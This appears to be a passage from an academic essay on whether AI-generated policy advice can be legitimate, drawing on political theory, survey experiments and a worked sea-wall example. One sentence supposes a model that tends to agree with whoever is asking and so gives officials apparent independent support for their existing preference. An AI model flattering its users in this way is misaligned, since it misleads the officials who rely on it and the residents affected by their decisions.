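Writers on technology often conflate perceived and normative legitimacy. Howe, Uyl-de Groot and Wehrens (2025), in *Legitimacy as Social Infrastructure*, reviewed 97 articles on legitimacy in health and technology and found no agreement about what the word means. Some authors used it interchangeably with acceptability or transparency. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, draw a parallel distinction between whether people trust an AI model and whether it deserves trust, and warn that using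 a model can feel safe when it is risky. Yet they also write that an information source's legitimacy depends on whether people believe it is credible, which conflates legitimacy with credibility, and whether a source is legitimate with whether people believe it is.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* makes the purely normative claim that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI systems would reduce political legitimacy. This claim rests on an argument about authority and decision-making, so a poll in which most people welcomed the arrangement would not refute it.

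### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Much of this work responded to complaints that the European Union's institutions had only an indirect mandate from voters. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' say in who governs and what the government does, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems, for example by creating a common market. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which lies between the two and comes from how openly and fairly officials make and apply the rules.

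Each of these can be a matter of fact or of belief. Citizens may have a real say in a policy, or only think they have one. Engel points out that individual voters can hardly verify their influence on a particular decision, so in practice much depends on what they believe.

A laboratory experiment by Engel, Mittone and Morreale suggests that people may also value a say for more practical reasons than theorists suppose. Participants did a tedious task for a fixed income and were supposed to pay 30% of it as tax, which went to one of ten organisations chosen at random. They could give up a little more of their income for some influence over where the tax went. The more influence an arrangement offered, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most participants also believed, correctly, that the others would choose organisations acceptable to them. The researchers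 concluded that people had bought a say mainly to get the result they wanted, rather than from a taste for participation. Residents who demand a seat on a planning committee may likewise want a different plan, and the seat alone may not satisfy them.

Advisers do not govern, so they can have these kinds of legitimacy only in part. No electorate chose them or can remove them. At most, they can derive input legitimacy from an elected government that appointed them and answers for their work. In a looser sense, advice has input legitimacy if the people it affects had a say in the questions, options and values that went into it.

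Throughput legitimacy suits advice best. Advisers can explain their method, disclose conflicts of interest, treat objections from different parties alike and record what changed in response. When the advice comes from an AI model, most of these duties fall to the officials who use it.

Output legitimacy, which depends on results, is the hardest kind for an adviser to claim. With advice on a sea wall, for example, the council decides whether to build it, the sea takes decades to rise, and luck affects the outcome however careful the recommendation was. Before anyone acts on the advice, its results can only be predicted. Someone judging it at that stage can examine how its makers worked and who had a say, but must take its success on trust.

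### Legitimacy as recognition

Abiri, a legal scholar, argues for understanding legitimacy as recognition, which means a widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. Abiri starts by distinguishing performance from authorisation. Social media companies performed well in letting far more people publish and organise than before. But many users still wanted to know why a handful of firms should decide what everyone could say and see, and the companies could not answer that question by improving their software.

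Recognition also has practical effects. The psychologist Tom Tyler has found that people often accept a decision that goes against them if they had a chance to speak, the authority seemed neutral, and someone respectfully explained the reasons. A government that attributes all opposition to ignorance will keep improving its model and its leaflets. If it treats opposition as a possible sign that something is missing, it may discover that the objectors do not dispute the model's accuracy but want to know who authorised its use.

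Abiri proposes that governments set the rules for AI through institutions that the public already regards as authoritative, explain those rules in familiar forms, and offer anyone affected an impartial review. The article is mainly about AI that exercises power, for example by ranking posts or sorting benefit claims, but the proposals can be scaled down for advice. A town council could debate the model's instructions in open session, publish its analysis in the same format as other committee papers, and let residents ask an independent reviewer to re-examine that analysis.

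The recognition view is particularly attractive in contested decisions because the parties disagree about values and may therefore also disagree about what fair treatment requires. Asking them whether they recognise the advice as legitimate at least prevents an expert from declaring for them that they have had a fair hearing.

### Manufactured recognition

But recognition alone can't make advice legitimate, because a government can win it through deception. A department could hold a consultation and ignore the replies, publish a statement of method that its staff never follow, and appoint a review board with no power to change anything. On the recognition view, the department's advice would still be legitimate if these steps impressed the public.

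Abiri calls this danger legitimacy-washing and draws on Lauren Edelman's account of how organisations earn deference by displaying policies and procedures that change little in practice. Engel adds that governments have always managed public perceptions and can now use AI to tailor the message to each reader.

The reply that such displays backfire once people see them as theatre holds only for clumsy displays, because people don't recognise skilful ones as theatre. Abiri has a better reply, which sets three conditions: those who claim to represent the public must do so credibly, ordinary people must be able to understand the reasons, and a review must be able to change the outcome. These conditions concern the process itself, and an audience can be mistaken about whether a department has met them, so insisting on them adds a normative standard to the recognition view. Abiri can do this without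 contradiction, because the article openly uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense and never offers recognition as proof that a power deserves it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that people's acceptance of a power does not count in its favour if the power itself produced that acceptance. For advice, the test is whether people would still accept it if they knew how the department had made it and won them over. This test discounts acceptance gained through the sham consultation. It is less useful when people reject advice out of prejudice, for example because its author is a foreigner, since they may know everything about how the author worked and still reject it.

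### Experiments on political decisions

Only a few experiments have directly measured the perceived legitimacy of AI in politics. In an early one, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), 572 online respondents each judged one of three ways of making decisions in the European Union: by politicians and officials, as now, by an AI system alone, or by politicians together with an AI system. Respondents rated the existing arrangement highest for input legitimacy. For throughput and output legitimacy, the researchers found no difference between the existing arrangement and the combined one. Respondents tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

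The experiment predates the spread of chatbots, and the arrangements were hypothetical. Still, people objected far more to replacing politicians than to giving them AI support, and this main contrast has held up reasonably well.

A later experiment is closer to real advice. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 people in Germany about choosing sites for wind turbines. Half read that an AI system proposed the sites using technical, geographical and local acceptance data, and the rest read that a citizens' council made the preliminary selection. In both versions, the regional authority made the final decision.

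Respondents then said how far they agreed with statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process." They rated the arrangement with AI slightly lower on this group of statements, which measured input legitimacy. The researchers detected no difference in throughput legitimacy, measured by whether people found the process fair, satisfactory and appropriate, or in output legitimacy, which covered the likely results and people's agreement with the decision. Half the respondents also read a government minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, which made no significant difference to how they compared the two arrangements.

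The small gap in input legitimacy is surprising, since a citizens' council gives some residents a seat, while the AI system only processed data about them. Perhaps few respondents expected to sit on such a council themselves. The two descriptions may also have been too similar. Respondents rated the role of technology on a five-point scale at about 3.6 for the AI version and about 3.2 for the council version, so many readers of the council version thought technology mattered there too. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the versions differed in the form of participation as well as in the use of AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of AI.

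The researchers collected their data in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In a separate German survey that they cite, only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. Reactions in the experiment were mild by contrast, which suggests that people who dislike the general idea may tolerate a specific arrangement in which an authority keeps the final say. The source of the data may also affect how people react. Lünich and colleagues cite Waldman and Martin, who reported that people see decisions as less legitimate when they rest on general data from the internet than when they rest on data gathered for the purpose. Language models learn largely from general text on the internet, so a council that uses one might do well to say which local evidence it gave the model.

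### Experiments on advice and policy texts

Most other experiments have measured credibility, even when the researchers describe their results in terms of legitimacy. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults three conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice about eggs and cholesterol, chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The researchers told each participant that all the advice came from a human nurse, from an "AI nurse" with medical training data, or from ChatGPT. They had written all the conversations with ChatGPT and edited them, so only the label differed between groups.

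For the first two conversations, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at an average of 3.53 out of 5, against 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The gap was smaller when they rated whether the patient should follow the advice, with 3.36 out of 4 for the human nurse and about 3.2 for either AI. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12, although both were accurate. This difference was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for cholesterol.

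People who were sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18). The researchers also expected participants to see AI advice as less politically biased than a nurse's, but participants did not.

Landrum and colleagues conclude that people regard AI as a competent and legitimate source of advice, but their questions support the claim about competence better than the one about legitimacy. They asked about credibility, competence, benevolence and political slant, but not about who had a say in the advice or whether its makers had respected different interests. Participants were also judging a stranger's private medical choice, where such questions hardly arise. The researchers removed anyone who could not correctly name the source, so the results describe people who had noticed the label, and many readers of a real policy paper won't notice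 it.

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). The participants came from a panel that a polling firm had recruited at random from postal addresses. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

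The loss of perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused some of it. More than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology or were unsure, so the effect may well have changed since. The experiment also covered only one policy and a single reading of one article. Readers may doubt an article about basic income but keep an opinion they formed years earlier. A label might matter more for an unfamiliar local plan, because people have fewer settled opinions about it.

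The experiment closest to the framework of credibility, salience and legitimacy comes from CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres. In *Man vs. Machine*, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) gave 366 readers in eleven African and Asian countries a short blog post about a research paper on food. Either researchers or ChatGPT-4 had written the post, and the experimenters separately varied what they told readers about its author, so two of the four groups received false information. Readers rated the posts on statements drawn partly from Cash and colleagues.

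On a scale from 0 to 4, posts by human writers whom the experimenters correctly described as human averaged 2.97. AI-written posts that they passed off as human scored 0.198 lower. Telling readers that a human-written post came from AI lowered its score by 0.065, which could easily be chance. When an AI-written post carried a truthful label, a further 0.205 came back, so the difference from the human posts was

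$$-0.065 - 0.198 + 0.205 = -0.058.$$

Ratings of overall quality followed the same pattern. Among readers, 70% gave a high rating to human posts with a truthful label, about 54% to AI posts passed off as human, and about 65% to AI posts with a truthful label.

Keenan and colleagues conclude that disclosure removes the penalty for using AI, because readers punish ambiguity about who did the work. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The recovery of 0.205 was not statistically significant, though the recovery in the share of high ratings was. The disclosure also included a statement that the researchers had reviewed and edited the post and took full responsibility for it, while the label for human posts did not. Readers may have been responding to this promise of accountability, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of honesty about AI.

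One of the statements, on whether the post represented a range of views, came close to measuring legitimacy, and readers rated AI-written posts lower on it. The others mostly concerned clarity, relevance and presentation, which belong under salience. Four in five readers had at least a master's degree, and many worked in research, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of farmers who might be affected by a policy based on the post.

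Effects on scales of different lengths are easier to compare as shares of the whole scale:

$$\frac{\text{rating with AI} - \text{rating without AI}}{\text{highest possible rating} - \text{lowest possible rating}}.$$

| Experiment | What people rated | What this measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrum and colleagues | Credibility of health advice | Credibility | −10% (AI nurse), −8% (ChatGPT) |
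| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of a policy article | Credibility | −4% |
| Keenan and colleagues | Quality of a research blog post | Mostly salience | −5% (AI hidden), −1% (AI disclosed) |
| Lünich and colleagues | Citizens' influence on the decision | Input legitimacy | Slightly lower |
| Lünich and colleagues | Fairness of the process | Throughput legitimacy | None detected |

The changes are small, and those in credibility don't reveal what would happen to legitimacy, which can fail separately.

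### What an assessor can learn from the measurements

Researchers can run a survey experiment before a government acts, so it can help people assess advice in advance. A council could show residents two accounts of how it might prepare a flood plan and ask which they consider fairer. Separate questions about influence, process and results would show where an arrangement is weak. If residents trust the analysis but feel they had no say, further technical checks won't help much.

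The choice of respondents matters a great deal. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted wind farms on land in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of home. Their own sample matched the adult population in age, sex and education, so it can't show how people beside a proposed site would react. Imagine a survey in which 95 of every 100 respondents live far from any site and 70% of them approve of the advice, while only 10% of the five who live nearby do. Overall approval is

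$$0.95 \times 70\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 67\%,$$

and the headline figure hides nearly unanimous opposition among the people with most to lose.

People's opinion of the outcome also affects their opinion of the process. Lünich and colleagues cite studies of courts in which people who disliked a ruling saw the court or judge behind it as less legitimate. An assessor who asks about a plan after announcing its recommendation may therefore mostly learn who likes the recommendation. Asking about the procedure first would be better.

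A public survey cannot establish normative legitimacy, and treating high approval as proof of legitimacy would tempt departments to improve the presentation of advice instead of the procedure behind it. Judging normative legitimacy also requires records of how officials prepared the advice and evidence about the model itself. Engel reports an experiment in which researchers gave four language models moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the three dilemmas, Claude's answers tended strongly against sacrificing anyone, while the other three models' answers accepted the sacrifice. When the researchers instructed the models to follow a particular moral theory, Gemini's answers largely followed it and Llama's barely changed. A resident reading a model's recommendation on hospital closures could not detect such a leaning, and so could not take it into account when answering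 a survey.

Assessors can narrow the gap between perceived and normative legitimacy by informing people before asking for their views. They could tell respondents who chose the options, what instructions the model received, which objections officials rejected and what tests had revealed about the model's leanings. Respondents' approval would still not prove that the advice deserved it, but good publicity alone would be less likely to win that approval.

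## Whether accurate advice is enough

Someone who has followed the argument about fair procedure might ask why it matters if the advice is right. Suppose that an AI model predicts sea levels, building costs and flood damage without error. A council could then be tempted to skip the consultation and do what the model recommends. The case against this has three premises:

1. A recommendation needs value judgements as well as facts.
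2. The people it affects reasonably disagree about those values.
3. Being right gives no one the standing to settle those values for others.

If all three hold, advice can get every fact right and still be illegitimate, because it has settled a dispute about values on behalf of people who never agreed to that. Accuracy still matters, because a town that follows a fair procedure can still flood if it relies on a wrong estimate of the sea level.

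### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company needs to be very confident that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but it could accept a much weaker test of whether the tablets are the right shade of blue. Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

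A little arithmetic shows where the values come in. Let $h$ be the probability, given the evidence, that a chemical is harmful. Regulating a harmless chemical costs $A$, and failing to regulate a harmful one costs $B$. Regulation has the lower expected cost when

$$hB > (1-h)A, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad h > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should act when $h$ is above 50%. If missing a real harm is nine times as bad as acting needlessly, the threshold falls to 10%. Laboratory work can improve the estimate of $h$, but it can't show how much an illness matters compared with a factory's costs.

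Rudner and Hempel were concerned with the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, to argue that the same problem arises much earlier. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that became central to how regulators set limits on dioxins. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote. Their re-evaluation led Maine to relax its regulations.

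A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as harmless will miss some cancers, while classing them all as malignant will raise false alarms, which may lead to needlessly strict rules. The usual precaution is to hide which animals received which dose, but it could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver. The pathologists could therefore foresee which way their calls on borderline slides would shift the result.

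The size of the study left room for another judgement. Each dose group had 50 female rats. If a low dose gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, the chance that no rat in the group gets such a cancer is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

The lowest dose in the Dow study produced no significant increase in tumours. Some toxicologists took this as a sign that dioxins are harmless below some threshold. Critics replied that 50 rats were too few to reveal a small effect. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with just 200 rats cost about 3 million dollars.

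Douglas thinks that values can help determine how much evidence is enough but aren't evidence themselves, so scientists may not believe whatever suits their politics. The first premise still holds in this more limited form. Even a perfect AI summary of the dioxin research would pass on the pathologists' judgements along with their counts, and an official reading it would see only a number of tumours.

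### Vaccines for children

*Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) recounts how UK and US expert bodies gave different advice in 2021 on vaccinating children aged 12 to 15 against COVID-19. The UK's vaccination committee recommended against it, citing considerable uncertainty about safety. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it because the benefits outweighed the risks. A few days after the committee's report, the UK government authorised the vaccine for this age group, taking into account the effects of isolation on mental health and schooling.

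Watson treats the disagreement between the British and American experts as one about facts, because the evidence was new. The British committee and the British government, by contrast, were answering different questions, because the committee weighed medical benefits against medical risks and the government also counted the harm of missing school. A model with perfect information about the vaccine's side effects could have settled much of the experts' disagreement. Somebody would still have had to decide whether to count missed school, and how to weigh a lost week of it against a rare side effect.

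### Counting home and community

The coastal town's choice between a wall, staged protection and relocation is an easy test of the first premise. The original comparison included only money, and the wall had the smallest maximum regret. If the council adds 20 million for the loss of home and community, relocation costs 110 million in both futures, and the other costs stay the same.

| Option | Cost, low rise | Cost, high rise | Regret, low rise | Regret, high rise | Maximum regret |
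|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Stages | 40 | 115 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Relocation | 110 | 110 | 70 | 10 | 70 |

The recommendation changes from the wall to stages, although neither option's cost has changed. Under high rise, the cheapest option used to be relocation, at 90, and is now the wall, at 100. Stages therefore costs 15 more than the cheapest option, instead of 25 more.

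The council does not need to agree that the loss is exactly 20 million. If $v$ is the value of the lost homes and community in millions, the maximum regret of stages is $25 - v$ for $v$ up to 10 and 15 for any higher value, while the wall's is always 20. The recommendation therefore switches from the wall to stages once $v$ exceeds 5. Under this rule, residents who put the loss at 8 million and residents who put it at 80 million should both prefer stages.

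Many decision theorists consider this rule, known as minimax regret, irrational because striking a losing option from the list can change the winner. A critic could therefore say that the reversal reveals a defect in the rule and nothing about values. But the recommendation also changes under two rules that don't have this defect:

| Rule | Advice if the loss counts as 0 | Advice if it counts as 20 million | Advice changes above |
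|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | Wall | Stages | 5 million |
| Lowest expected cost, with a 90% chance of high rise | Relocation | Wall | 6 million |
| Lowest cost in the worst case | Relocation | Wall | 10 million |

Sometimes the value placed on the community makes no difference to the recommendation. With a 30% chance of high rise, staged protection has the lowest expected cost whether the loss of community counts as nothing or as 20 million. So the first premise means that an adviser can't reach a recommendation without making some value judgements, not that every value judgement can change every recommendation. Leaving the community out of the table avoids an awkward discussion, but it has the same effect on the result as valuing the community at nothing. The choice between the three rules also depends partly on how much risk the town is willing to bear, which sea-level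 measurements can't determine.

### Reasonable disagreement

A family that has lived on the threatened streets for three generations may put the loss at far more than 20 million, while a tenant who arrived last year may put it close to zero and prefer the money for moving. They can disagree this much without either being wrong about the sea. Researchers could find out how many residents would lose touch with their neighbours, and the answer might change some minds, but people could accept that answer and still disagree about how much losing touch matters.

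Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, uses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's classification of kinds of uncertainty. More information may resolve uncertainty about facts, and agreeing on precise definitions can clear up some confusion about words and about what the problem is, but neither commonly reduces uncertainty about values. Nordström is concerned with people who are unsure of their own values. Disagreement between people who are sure of theirs is a different problem, but better data alone is unlikely to resolve either.

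Watson gives a similar example from medicine, in which a surgeon recommends an operation that would probably relieve a patient's chronic pain but would keep them from visiting their grandchildren for six months. The patient may refuse without doubting the surgeon's skill. Although the surgeon knows more about the operation, the patient is better placed to judge how much six months of visits matter.

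The second premise is that people *reasonably* disagree, so it doesn't cover every disagreement about values. A resident who opposes relocation because it would bring people of another race into the neighbourhood also disagrees about values, but few people would say the council must accommodate that view. Any account of reasonable disagreement has to exclude some opinions, and whoever decides which ones gains a lot of power. People may also mistake a misunderstanding for a conflict of values. Some of the opposition to relocation might disappear if residents learned that the whole street could move together.

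### Expertise and authority

Even if one answer to the value question is correct and somebody knows it, that person may have no right to impose it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. But he denies that those people should therefore rule, and he calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

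Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true and has implications for the law. If knowledge alone gave people the right to rule, that religion's followers would be entitled to govern everyone else, including those who sincerely doubt it. Most people would reject this, even if they believe their own religion is the true one.

Estlund concludes that expertise can justify power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Even a mistaken objection can count against that claim, as long as it isn't crazy or vicious. In a 2006 exchange in the online journal Cato Unbound, Estlund applied this to the idea of giving economists or the highly educated more votes. Researchers can check whether education correlates with known sources of bias such as class or race, but a reasonable citizen may still suspect that the educated share a bias nobody has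 identified. That suspicion is at least as reasonable about an AI model, whose training few citizens know anything about.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the exchange, pointed out in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities also boss people around. He noted that economists who stopped a majority from imposing a tariff would mostly be protecting consumers from interference. He added that if it is arrogant to rule others because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to rule them without knowing better. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, he argued that "because I know best" is a better justification than "because there are more of us", and suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy is right.

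Caplan is right that numbers alone justify little, but Estlund doesn't rely on numbers. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could replace elections with coin tosses, which give everybody the same chance of getting their way. Estlund thinks people want more from a procedure, and compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is wrong, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and partly because reasonable people can accept how they work. The procedure's authority therefore depends partly on its accuracy. The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss, because Estlund only conjectures that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom would be acceptable to all reasonable people, and somebody who already favoured rule by experts could define "reasonable" differently.

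Advice raises a further difficulty for the third premise, because advisers can't compel anyone. A model that recommends a wall doesn't force anyone to pay for it. But officials can use advice to justify compelling people. Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, describes the British government's press conferences early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the prime minister stood between the chief medical officer and the chief scientific adviser and the government presented its policy as "following the science". When officials speak this way, the value judgements in the advice can acquire the force of law without any elected person having defended them. The third premise applies much less to a council that has seen the judgements, argued about them and made its own.

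### Leaving the values to the council

Perhaps advisers could avoid the problem by making more cautious claims. The philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz accepts that scientists would need such values if they had to choose between plain claims such as "the chemical is harmful" and "the chemical is safe". But he argues that they can instead report a probability, a range if the evidence won't support a single probability, or an order of magnitude if it won't support a range. They can also state a disputed assumption as a condition. Once a claim is so cautious that nobody could reasonably doubt it, scientists no longer have to decide which mistake would be worse, and policymakers can apply their own values to the claim.

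The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has guidance for its authors on stating uncertainty, and Betz offers it as a working example. The method would also suit the coastal town, where the adviser could write that, under minimax regret, the wall is the better choice if the loss of community is worth less than 5 million, and stages are better if it is worth more. Both advocates and opponents of relocation could accept that sentence. An AI model can produce such conditional advice quickly and recalculate it for any figure a resident suggests.

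Douglas had already raised a difficulty with leaving values to the users of research. Scientists take many of the risks of error early on, and the users never hear about them. The seven pathologists could have reported a four-to-three vote on a slide, but they could hardly have attached a probability to every judgement in a two-year study, and a regulator could hardly have read the result. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that the climate panel still has to translate its findings for its audience, and that the argument from inductive risk therefore still applies to its work. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also argues that advisers must make value judgements, for fundamental practical reasons.

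Caution can also make advice less useful. A claim that the sea will rise by between a few centimetres and several metres is almost certainly true but of little use to an engineer. Narrowing the range makes the claim more useful but also more likely to be wrong, and how far an adviser should narrow it again depends on how harmful the mistakes would be.

Betz's proposal is still a good guide to writing advice. Hedging can remove the largest and most obvious value judgements from a recommendation and leave them to people entitled to make them, though smaller ones remain in the choice of data, categories and models. But an adviser who hedges well no longer claims that accuracy is enough, because conditional advice leaves the council with a decision to make.

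### Deferring to a better track record

Hurricane forecasting is perhaps the best case for deferring to AI. A model predicts where a storm will be in three days, and three days later anyone can measure the error. AI models are now often more accurate than the official forecasts. A mayor who ignored these models because residents hadn't helped design them would put lives at risk. People also defer to pilots and pharmacists every day without asking for a say in their methods.

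A good record is a strong reason to believe a forecast but a weaker reason to follow a recommendation, even for hurricanes. As with the chemical, whether to evacuate at a 10% or a 30% chance of a direct hit depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A needless evacuation is expensive, and people may ignore the next warning. Residents mostly agree that protecting their lives is worth a wasted journey, so the values behind the decision get little attention, though they get more in a town where many people can't afford to leave.

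It also takes many results to establish a track record. Suppose human advisers are right about 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a model is right 80% of the time. By a standard calculation, a fair test needs about 150 separate results to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Weather forecasters can collect results quickly, although successive forecasts of the same storm aren't fully separate. But a town builds a sea wall perhaps twice a century. Even if researchers pooled results from 150 towns, they would have to wait decades, and the model would no longer be in use by then.

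The council can still check the model's past estimates of building costs, its short-range predictions of sea level and its arithmetic, and a good record on these is a reason to trust those parts of the advice. But the model can't have such a record for the 20 million assigned to home and community, because nothing that happens later will show that the figure was right.

A model could predict how residents will feel about each option in twenty years, and researchers could eventually compare the predictions with surveys. A defender of deference might cite the results as evidence about values. They would be useful, but because people adapt, later satisfaction could support whichever option the council had chosen. Residents who moved may be glad they did, but they might also have been glad if they had stayed behind a wall.

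Accurate advice can also fail to improve decisions even when the results are later known. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) discusses AI models for radiologists that matched or exceeded human experts in accuracy. Some of these models led radiologists to make worse decisions or took more time than they were worth. Advice can improve a judgement only by contradicting it, and the expert then has to work out which is right. Suppose that a radiologist misreads 10 scans in 100. A model that misreads only 8, all of them among the same 10, can correct at most two of the radiologist's mistakes. A less accurate model that misreads 15 other scans may be more useful, because it could correct all 10 mistakes if the radiologist knew when to believe it.

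### Human advisers have values too

If the three premises disqualify AI-generated advice, they also disqualify most of the advice that governments have received from people. The pathologists who disagreed about the rat livers were all human, and economists, engineers and civil servants also decide what to count and how much evidence is enough, often without noticing.

This is correct, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a human adviser as such. Accuracy isn't enough for a human or an AI. A council that rejected the model's table and then accepted a consultant's table with the same omissions would have gained nothing. Some practical differences remain, and not all of them count against AI.

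If 100 towns each hire their own consultant, some consultants will value old neighbourhoods highly and others won't, but if all 100 ask the same model in similar words, one leaning may affect every town. Engel reports an experiment with moral dilemmas which suggests that such leanings depend on which model an official happens to use, and that telling the model which values to apply won't reliably remove them.

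The wording of a request can also bring in values. "How should the town protect its historic streets?" is likely to produce different advice from "What is the cheapest way to reduce flood losses?", even if the same official asks both. A model that tends to agree with whoever is asking would make this worse, because officials who already favoured the wall would receive what looked like independent support for it.

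On the other hand, models are easier to test than people. In an afternoon, a council can ask a model the same question a hundred times in different words, without the model remembering its earlier answers, which it can't do with a consultant. It can describe relocation once as a fresh start and once as the loss of a neighbourhood, present the request as coming from a homeowner and then from a taxpayer on higher ground, and count how often the recommendation changes. If the model recommends the wall in 90 of 100 runs under one description and in 50 under the other, the description is affecting the recommendation. A stable answer would suggest that the wording has little effect, but the model could still be giving the same slanted answer every time.

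Another difference is in how people receive the advice. MacQuillan, in *Public policymaking*, argues that AI makes policy appear "data-driven" and therefore objective, especially in disputes over matters such as rationing public services. The essay is a polemic, and some of its technical claims are out of date, such as that AI models can't produce genuine insights, but its point about objectivity doesn't depend on them. That point matters more as models improve, because a long record of correct forecasts makes it easier to forget that a recommendation contains more than forecasts. Experiments on public perception have more mixed results, because people often rate advice slightly lower when they know it came from AI.

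### Trusting a recommendation

Bennett's account of trust explains why a person can believe everything an expert says and still have no reason to follow the expert's advice. Epistemic trust means believing something because another person says it is true. Recommendation trust means believing that one should do something because another person says so. Good reason to think the expert is competent and sincere is roughly enough for epistemic trust, but Bennett argues that recommendation trust requires more.

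In the main example, a doctor tells a patient that resuscitation outside hospital has a 20% chance of saving someone whose heart has stopped, and the patient has good reason to believe this. The doctor then recommends signing a form that refuses resuscitation, because failed attempts can be distressing and undignified. The doctor may have good reasons for thinking so, but a patient who believes in preserving life whatever the circumstances doesn't share them, and so may have no reason to sign. Bennett therefore adds the condition that the patient must have good reason to believe the recommendation serves the patient's own interests. These can include interests the patient doesn't currently recognise, such as giving up smoking.

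Openness about method doesn't meet this condition by itself, because an expert can disclose every assumption and still give advice against the listener's interests. Bennett thinks people can instead gain confidence from knowing that their interests played a significant part in the procedure that produced the advice. They then don't have to inspect each assumption themselves.

Watson objects to making an expert's authority depend on trust of this kind, mainly in response to an article by Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik. They use Bennett's term and argue that experts on matters of public interest have authority only if the public trusts them. Watson replies that recommendation trust isn't necessary for authority, because Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, was right even though nobody believed her. It isn't sufficient either, because everybody can trust a fraud. In Watson's view, people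 who have seen the evidence that someone is a genuine expert would be irresponsible not to believe that person.

This is persuasive about beliefs, but it weakens Bennett's position less than it may appear to, because Bennett asks when people have good reason to act. In Watson's own example of the surgeon and the grandchildren, a patient accepts an expert's authority but reasonably declines the recommendation.

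Bennett's condition has a different weakness when applied to public decisions. A doctor normally advises one patient, while the adviser to a coastal town advises thousands of people whose interests conflict. A wall may serve the families behind it and harm those whose beach it destroys, so no recommendation could satisfy the condition for everyone. Self-interest may also be the wrong test. A resident who lives safely on a hill gains nothing from the wall but might agree to pay for it because it seems fair. A better test would be whether residents have good reason to think that the adviser took their values seriously, even if other values prevailed.

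In *Objectivity, shared values, and trust*, Metzen (2024) argues that people can trust experts whose values they don't share. Metzen distinguishes trust from reliance. A driver relies on a car and is disappointed when it breaks down, but can't feel betrayed by it, because a car makes no commitments. Scientists do make commitments, some of them through their professional role, and people can trust them to keep those commitments without sharing their values. Metzen calls this a thinner kind of trust than one based on shared values. It may be enough for many purposes, though people may want the thicker kind when they have a lot to lose. For example, a parent may trust vaccine researchers to follow their methods and still worry that they care more about public health than about one particular child.

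On this view, an AI model seems more like the car, at least for now, because it is doubtful that a model can make commitments of its own. The department using the model can promise to publish the instructions it gave the model, test the model for slant before using it, and call a vote on the value assigned to a lost neighbourhood. Residents who would have chosen a different value can still hold the department to those promises.

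## Revisability

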